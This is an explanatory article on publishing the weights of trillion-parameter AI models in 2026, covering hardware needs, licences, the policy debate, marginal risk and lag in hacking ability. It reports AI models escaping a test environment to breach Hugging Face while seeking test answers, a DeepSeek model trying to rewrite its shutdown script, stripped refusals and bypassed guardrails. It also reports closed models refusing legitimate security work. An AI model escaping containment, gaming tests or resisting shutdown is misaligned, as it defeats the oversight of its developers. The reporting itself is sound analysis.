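# Publishing the weights of very large AI models in 2026: timing, licences and safety

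## What is published when a very large model is released openly

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. They hold what the network learned from its training data, and a fairly ordinary program can use them to turn a question into an answer by multiplying and adding. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. A closed model's weights, such as those of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface (API).

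Developers have published weights for years. *Open Language Models*, a lecture by Nathan Lambert (2026), starts its timeline with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. The largest models released in 2026 are bigger than earlier ones. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and several other developers released models with between half a trillion and 1.6 trillion.

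### The files, and which version of the model they hold

An open release is a folder on a hosting site, usually Hugging Face. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the site's record for a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), lists 141 files of weights, a configuration file that describes the network's architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces (tokens) that the model reads. The rest is mostly a template for laying out conversations, a licence, a description of the model (the "model card") and some benchmark results. The folder contains no training data. Some developers publish more. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run K3 efficiently.

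The weights in such a folder are one checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. Training a little longer changes the weights and produces a different model with the same size and structure. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power spent on the last phase of training. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, with different values.

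The checkpoint that people have tried on a hosted service may not be the one they later download. The French company Mistral previewed its Large 4 model in October 2026 and trained it for three more weeks before publishing the weights. In that time the model's score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41%, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta also changed its model, giving the open version extra safety training, according to the Muse Spark Open model card quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Developers therefore have to check whether test results from one checkpoint still hold for the next.

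### Total and active parameters

Nearly all models of this size use a design called a mixture of experts, which splits most of the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a model with 93 layers, all but one of which contain 896 separate blocks of weights called experts. In each of these layers, a small routing component picks 16 of the 896 for each token. Two further experts process every token, as do the attention components, which relate the token to the text before it. About 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, take part in processing one token, and these are called the active parameters.

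The experts make up almost the whole file. Those that the router chooses among hold about 2.7 of the 2.8 trillion parameters, assuming each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers. That is the usual construction and fits the dimensions on the model card.

The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic the model does. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so K3 needs about 0.2 trillion operations per token, while a model that used all its weights every time would need 5.6 trillion. This is why such a large model can answer quickly and at a tolerable price. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. Any of the 896 experts may be needed for the next token, and fetching them from a disk each time would be far too slow, so an operator has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters loaded even though more than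 96% of them are unused at any moment.

### How much storage, and how many GPUs

The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (TB), according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Dividing by the number of parameters gives the space that each one takes:

1.56 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 2.8 trillion parameters ≈ 4.5 bits per parameter

Developers commonly train models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision K3 would take 2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 TB. Moonshot reduces this through quantisation, which means rounding each weight so that it fits into fewer bits. Its chosen format, MXFP4, stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The rest of the published size probably comes from parts of the network that Moonshot left at higher precision.

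Rounding a finished model's weights usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Moonshot instead rounded the weights during the later stages of training, so the network learned to work with coarse weights. The 4-bit files are thus K3's normal form, and the 5.6 TB figure is only a point of comparison. Z.ai chose 8 bits for most of GLM-5.3, whose 753.3 billion parameters take up 755.7 gigabytes (GB), almost exactly one byte each. It published a 16-bit version the same day.

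To answer at a useful speed, a model has to be loaded into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPU has 141 GB of memory, and the newer B300 has 288 GB. The smallest number of GPUs that can hold each model is its file size divided by the memory of one GPU, rounded up.

| Model and precision | Size of the weights | H200 GPUs | B300 GPUs |
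|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published (about 4.5 bits) | 1.56 TB | 12 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 40 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 as published (about 8 bits) | 0.76 TB | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 at 16 bits | 1.5 TB | 11 | 6 |

Real installations need more GPUs than this, because each conversation also takes up memory and servers of this class typically come with eight GPUs. APXML's *GLM-5.3*, a hardware calculator, gives 16 H200s for the 16-bit version, while dividing the size of the weights by the memory per GPU gives 11. K3 as published fits on a single server with eight B300s, which have 2.3 TB of memory in total, but at 16 bits it would need three such servers. Dell lists one of its B300 servers, the XE9780, as compatible with K3.

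Running the largest open model takes one very expensive machine. A mid-sized company or a university can buy one, and others can rent one by the hour, but it is far beyond a home computer. The hardware requirements tend to fall after a release because other people compress the weights further. By 2 September 2026, eight days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, outsiders had released versions in at least five compressed formats, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Mistral itself released a quantised version of Large 4, which runs on four GPUs.

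Cost and effort still hold back many who could run a model themselves. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, making it the most common answer. Most people who use a model of K3's size will use a copy hosted by a company. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The hardware needed therefore limits how many organisations operate a copy and decide how it behaves, but has little effect on how many people can use one.

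### Open weights and open-source AI

News reports often call these models "open source". In software, that term means that anyone may read, change and reuse a program's source code. Weights, however, are produced by training, and nobody can use them to work out which data went in or to repeat the training. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore has a separate definition for AI. That definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system, along with the freedom to use the AI system for any purpose.

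Very large models do not meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the "data recipe" that the definition requires. (The ten points that Mozilla prints beside this finding come from the OSI's older definition for software, which does not mention training data.) Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as "Pure Open" because it carries the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the material. The licence satisfies the part of the definition about freedom of use, but not the part about data. Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight", which Willison approves of.

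Some AI models are open source in the full sense. Lambert lists Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code. Other developers release part of this material. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Xiaomi published some of the training environments for its MiMo-V2.6 models, which *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes as rare at that scale. For trillion-parameter models, "open" nearly always means that developers release the weights without the training data and code.

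### The main releases of 2026

Before K3, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters. They included DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) noted. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates the GLM-5.2 repository to 16 June. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the K3.1 Pro release on 5 November. In the table, "T" stands for trillion and "B" for billion parameters. "Own licence" means the developer wrote its own terms, typically with conditions for large businesses.

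| Model | Developer | Size | Weights published | Licence type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 1.6T total | by July | MIT (DeepSeek's usual licence) | Prothom Alo; ChinaTechNews |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | see its model card | June | MIT | SemiAnalysis |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8T total, 104B active | July | own licence | Moonshot AI; Willison |
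| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 753B total | August | own licence, close to MIT | *GLM-5.3*; noze |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek (China) | 552B total, 16B active | October | MIT | Brand and Lambert |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 816B total, 42B active | October | own licence, with a list of forbidden uses | Lambert |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | 501B total, 23B active | October | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | Brand and Lambert |
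| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1T total, 52B active | October | see its model card | Stanciuc |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8T total, about 104B active | November | see its model card | TechNode |

The list omits many models, including Alibaba's Qwen family. Its Western entries are all from October. Lambert wrote that month that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. More Western open models have followed. At the start of December, Lambert and Brand (2026) discussed two of them in *Podcast #21*: Amazon's Ergo and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines.

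### Why a developer cannot take a release back

A developer can delete its model's folder from Hugging Face, which stops new downloads from that address but does not affect existing copies. noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 by 2 September, and a later version of the model's Hugging Face record shows 442,064. These numbers overstate how many people hold the model, since one user or automated system may download the same files many times. Even a small fraction of them would be too many copies to recall. Other people also make compressed versions, which spread separately. One set, from the company Unsloth, had 74,544 downloads by 2 September. A file of weights is only data, so it does not transmit its location and the developer cannot disable it remotely.

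For the same reason, a developer cannot repair a model after publishing its weights. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a better checkpoint, but the old one still works for everyone who kept it. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes how Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in mid-2026, forcing every application built on them to switch models or break. AI Central counts independence from such decisions as an advantage of open weights, and for a business it plainly is one, but it also means that a developer cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be harmful.

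The developer also loses its serving-layer guardrails, which are the filters, monitoring and account bans that run on a provider's servers. Moonshot's model card reports examples of these guardrails intervening on an in-house benchmark of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. OpenAI's cyber safeguard stepped in on 10 tasks given to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and 13 triggered a "fallback", where the service hands the request to a different model. The published weights include none of these guardrails, so whoever downloads the model decides whether to add any filters.

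How much a provider's guardrails change a model's behaviour depends on the model and the behaviour. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that it tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The size of that gap may not generalise to other behaviours or models, but it shows that results from a hosted service can be a poor guide to what the bare weights will do. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model cleared for its hosted service now needs separate approval before its weights can be released for download.

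The released weights include the effects of refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Meta's additional safety training for Muse Spark Open was meant to make the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta still recommends that users add their own guardrails, but it cannot make them do so. Because refusals are stored in the weights, a user who can retrain the model can also try to remove the refusals.

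## The case for publishing the weights and the case against

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone knows what people will do with the model, and cannot undo publication. The argument over publishing became public in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and Moonshot promised to publish its weights. Reports followed that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. Four days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July.

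### Private hosting and protection from withdrawal

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to the developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes this as particularly important in healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules limit where data may go. Sellers of closed models address this concern through contracts. Mozilla lists security certifications, compliance with US health-privacy law and a promise to retain no data among the areas where closed models still lead, because providers include them by default. These protections are enough for many firms. An organisation that hosts a model must also secure it, and 26% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models.

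A downloaded model also keeps working when a provider's service stops. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, according to Fortune (2026). A government could not switch off a downloaded model, though it could forbid companies to use it.

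Opponents of publishing reply that this protection covers everyone with a copy, including people the developer would want to cut off. The government acted in June after reports that someone had got around Fable's guardrails on cybersecurity tasks. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the company nor the government could have paused access while investigating.

### Research, prices and concentration of power

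With the weights, outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings or retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, which an API does not allow. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers undermine this when they retire models, and that safety filters rule out some studies, such as simulations of online behaviour that include toxic speech. They add that weights are not enough for some questions. To learn where a model's biases come from, for example, a researcher needs the training data, which developers of very large models do not publish.

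A developer could instead give selected researchers full access to an unpublished model. This would allow many safety studies without releasing the model to everyone, but the developer would choose who examines the model.

Mozilla's figures for September 2026 put the best open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index of ability, at 30% of the list price. Anyone with the hardware can host an open model, so competition between hosts should eventually push the price down towards the cost of running it. But most of the companies offering K3 on its first day charged the same as Moonshot. Prices can also rise, as they did in August when DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. Mozilla also found that open models reach production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which it attributes to a lack of good tools.

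Low prices benefit users but reduce the developer's revenue. Open models account for about a third of use but only 4% of the value captured, according to Tech Policy Press, so a developer that publishes its weights needs another way to pay for the next model.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for millions of people, while users of an open model can change its behaviour. Mozilla compares this with the early web, when one company tried to control how people accessed it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that if everyone depends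 on one model, a single failure or attack affects everyone.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, doubt that open weights help democratisation as much as their supporters hope. Kapoor and colleagues are more favourable, but still think open models are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing power less concentrated. This matters more for a model of K3's size, which only a well-funded organisation can run. Mozilla's own examples of ownership include speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone with no signal. These are good arguments for publishing small models, but much weaker ones for publishing the largest, which raise most of the concern about misuse.

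### Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff needed AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had touched. The staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

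Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the credentials in the log never left its systems. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the closed models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. By then OpenAI had admitted that the attackers were models it was testing. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that they had escaped from a closed test environment. They had been looking for the answers to OpenAI's tests, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

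This is a strong example for supporters of open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American developers should not restrict tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. The problem probably affects more than one company. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives an anecdotal account of private chat groups full of security researchers whose legitimate work sets off the filters.

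Mistral used the same argument to promote Large 4 in October. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said in Ortiz's *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (2026) that a company cannot protect itself with a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited".

A separate monitoring system had already detected the break-in, and GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct what had happened, so the case supports a narrower conclusion than some people have drawn from it. Hugging Face wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it.

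A closed provider could also approve security teams in advance and give them accounts with looser filters. This would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its stolen credentials to an outside company during an attack. A model on Hugging Face's own servers was clearly better for handling those credentials.

The harder objection is that attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. The letter's signatories argue that attackers already have advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Amodei doubts that broad access generally favours defenders, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence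 about cybersecurity but almost no evidence about biological weapons.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The main argument against publication is that developers lose control of their models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open models the "lifeblood" of open research, but warns that they can spread harmful abilities rapidly and irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. Amodei gives similar reasons for thinking that open models may be riskier than closed ones, and adds that their use is very difficult to monitor.

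Without monitoring, the developer of an open model may never learn of misuse. If someone uses a closed model to plan a series of attacks, the provider has a record of the requests and may notice the pattern. With an open model, the only record may be on the attacker's own computer. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that hosting companies know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. For a model as large as K3, this would cover most ordinary users, but an attacker with access to a suitable server could avoid it.

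Amodei does not want a ban. He calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and says that banning American businesses from using them would not reach the people he worries about, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness adds to the risk. In late September Anthropic went further, arguing that one model, GLM-5.3, poses a major risk of cyberattacks.

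Defenders of publication reply that closed models are less safe than they look. People break into companies, trick models into ignoring their filters and misuse accounts, and outsiders may never hear of it. The programmer antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while it tests a new model, and OpenAI's agents had just provided a small example. This is a good argument against trusting closed developers, but it does not show that publication is safe, since a laboratory can at least stop and change a misbehaving model that it has not released.

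Supporters also compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison works for mistakes that bother the user, such as insecure code, but not for deliberate misuse. A company installs a Linux update because the flaw endangers it, but someone who wants help with an attack has no reason to install a version of the model that refuses.

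People also disagree about how much proof a restriction should require. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. A similar rule applies to most technologies, but it suits open weights less well because proof of harm may arrive only after publication, when a restriction can no longer remove the copies.

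### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone prominent in this debate has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Huang said that "Free AI should be great for chips". Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Nvidia gains from having many customers, none of them big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. Mistral sells its customers independence from American providers. Dell and many of the hosting companies that signed the letter earn money when people run open models on their own machines or on rented servers.

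On the other side, Anthropic sells access to closed models, which cheap open ones undercut. Critics accuse it of using safety arguments to protect that business, which Amodei rejected in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Commercial interest does not fully explain the split, however, because Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and both signed the letter within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported.

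The academic work also has ties to industry. Kapoor and Bommasani's co-authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, as well as many university researchers.

All of this is a reason to give extra weight to what each side concedes against its own interest, though it doesn't refute any argument. The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

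### Marginal risk

A model that can explain how to do something harmful may add little danger if a search engine already gives the same explanation. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues brought the idea into the debate about open models in February 2024. They set out six steps for assessing any particular kind of misuse:

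1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that these gaps did not make the six studies wrong, only insufficient to show an added risk.

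The method gives different results for different threats. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk, because users could adapt open image models to a particular victim and run them on a phone, and there were already documented cases of harm. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, since attackers had used other tools for years and defenders could use the same models. This judgement rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The Hugging Face case shows how the first assumption can fail, at least for a few hours. The second dates from early 2024, when open models were far weaker than K3.

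Kapoor and colleagues also say that the method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of publication or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers have been slow to apply the method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available.

### How small steps add up

How much a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release therefore added little compared with those open models.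 But the best models on the test also came within five points of a human expert's estimated score, so the change was large compared with a world without AI.

Now suppose every developer compares its model only with the one before. Let R₀ be the risk before any release and Rₙ the risk after the nth. The marginal risks add up as follows:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that developers accept any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Thirty releases could then add 3 points, even though each one passed the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that it is worse for open models, because a developer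 can lower the baseline risk again by withdrawing a closed model, while an open model adds to it permanently.

If a closed model's guardrails work, it is less useful to an attacker than an open model with the same abilities, so a developer who compares abilities alone will underestimate what publication adds. This is why Kapoor and colleagues asked for the assessment to include existing defences, though they also warned against assuming that those defences work.

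In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen companies with published safety policies referred to competitors' models in this way. In principle, the least careful company could then set the standard for all of them. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising in its policy to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a second risky model adds no further risk. Attackers may not know about the first model or may find it hard to use, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. Accidents also increase with the number of users.

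A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risks. A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 1 − 0.2² = 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

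Marginal risk remains the right measure of whether withholding a particular model would prevent any harm. If an equally capable open model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one achieves little, and the developer gives up real benefits. But marginal risk does not show whether total risk has become too high. To show that, developers also have to report results against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent even in stating which baseline they use. A fixed baseline would not settle what any one company should do, though, because one company's restraint barely lowers the total. If the total is too high, the remedy has to be a limit that applies to all companies.

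### Leaving the field to Chinese models

Much of the American debate concerns the argument that if American developers hold back, the world will use Chinese models instead. Some evidence supports this. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China, though OpenRouter's traffic is only part of the market. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the think tank CSIS, warns that the American bet on the most advanced models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

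In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues for American open-weight models on safety grounds. He accepts that open weights carry these risks, but thinks American restraint would make matters worse, because Chinese models would spread anyway and might be more dangerous. The United States has more computing power and a strong safety research community, so it could develop better safeguards for open models and share them, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also expects China to take proposals for common rules more seriously if America has open models that the rules would restrict. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

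Amodei replies that the main danger is an authoritarian government that builds the most powerful AI and uses it for war or repression. Whether that government publishes the weights is irrelevant, and the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret and gives only to its army. He would rather restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. Huang does not share the alarm. He sees "zero possibility" of China driving American AI companies out of business and thinks Americans should use good Chinese models.

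Hedlin's argument also has a gap on misuse. Chinese open models would remain available after an American one was published. Ordinary businesses may switch to the American model, but an attacker will use whichever is most helpful. Publication would improve safety only if the new safeguards survived attempts to remove them and other developers adopted them. According to a recent preprint that Newsroom America mentions, no current method withstands every kind of tampering. The argument therefore gives a government good reason to fund research on safeguards, but it gives a developer with a dangerous model much less reason to publish it now.

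### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom would justify a small chance of disaster, but much of it is about facts that people could find out.

The most important consideration is probably how much time withholding a model gains. If another developer will publish an equally capable model next month, withholding achieves very little, but a year would let defenders repair a great deal of software. Open models are a few months behind closed ones, but for a developer about to publish the most capable open model, the relevant figure is how soon a second open model will match it.

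The two sides also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may well differ between cybersecurity and biology. They disagree, too, about how well guardrails on closed models stop serious attackers rather than security staff doing their jobs. If determined people can easily get past those guardrails, publication adds less risk than its critics think.

Finally, it is unclear how many of the benefits require publishing the very largest models. A smaller model may be enough for a hospital that wants to keep its records private. Hugging Face needed a model good enough to analyse a sophisticated attack, but nobody has yet shown how small that model could have been.

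## How soon the abilities of closed models become downloadable

How much time a developer gains by withholding a model depends on how quickly open models catch up. Researchers express this as a capability lag, the number of months before an open-weight model matches what a closed model could already do. They give open and closed models the same test, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates:

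lag = release date of the open model − release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and frontier models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on a set of short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 131 days later, on 16 June, so the lag on these tasks is about 4.3 months, which AISI rounds to 4.

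Open models will not necessarily match today's best closed model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same method to the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests that the firm Artificial Analysis publishes. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is for a score of 51, and the lag for 60 could be longer or shorter.

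The delay also depends on what is tested, because an open model can match closed models in one subject and be far behind in another. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was three months older. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the two scored almost the same, with 89.3 for Kimi and 89.8 for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Estimating how soon a dangerous ability will spread therefore requires testing that particular ability.

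### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it thought most likely to be the best at hacking when they were released. Its 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites, and cryptography. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

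GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI chose these 70 tasks from a set of 96 so it could compare the results with older ones. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which short tasks do not show. These are simulated computer networks in which a model has to link many steps together on its own. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.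 It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI estimates from these results that open models are 4 to 7 months behind. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. The lag may well have shrunk, but the evidence is limited. The new estimate comes from two models, and it applies mainly to GLM-5.2, because V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months on The Last Ones.

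The open models were also much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek has since raised its own. At the earlier prices, an attacker could have tried V4-Pro more than forty times for the price of one task with Opus 4.5. A test that gives every model the same number of attempts therefore tends to understate what an attacker with a fixed budget can do with a cheap open model.

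AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its tools and prompts to them. It treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. When a model stalls on a range, AISI also cannot tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after AISI asked a few more times, so refusals made little difference.

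The study's most important limit was that it could not show whether open models would soon repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

### Kimi K3

The first indication came from Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results.

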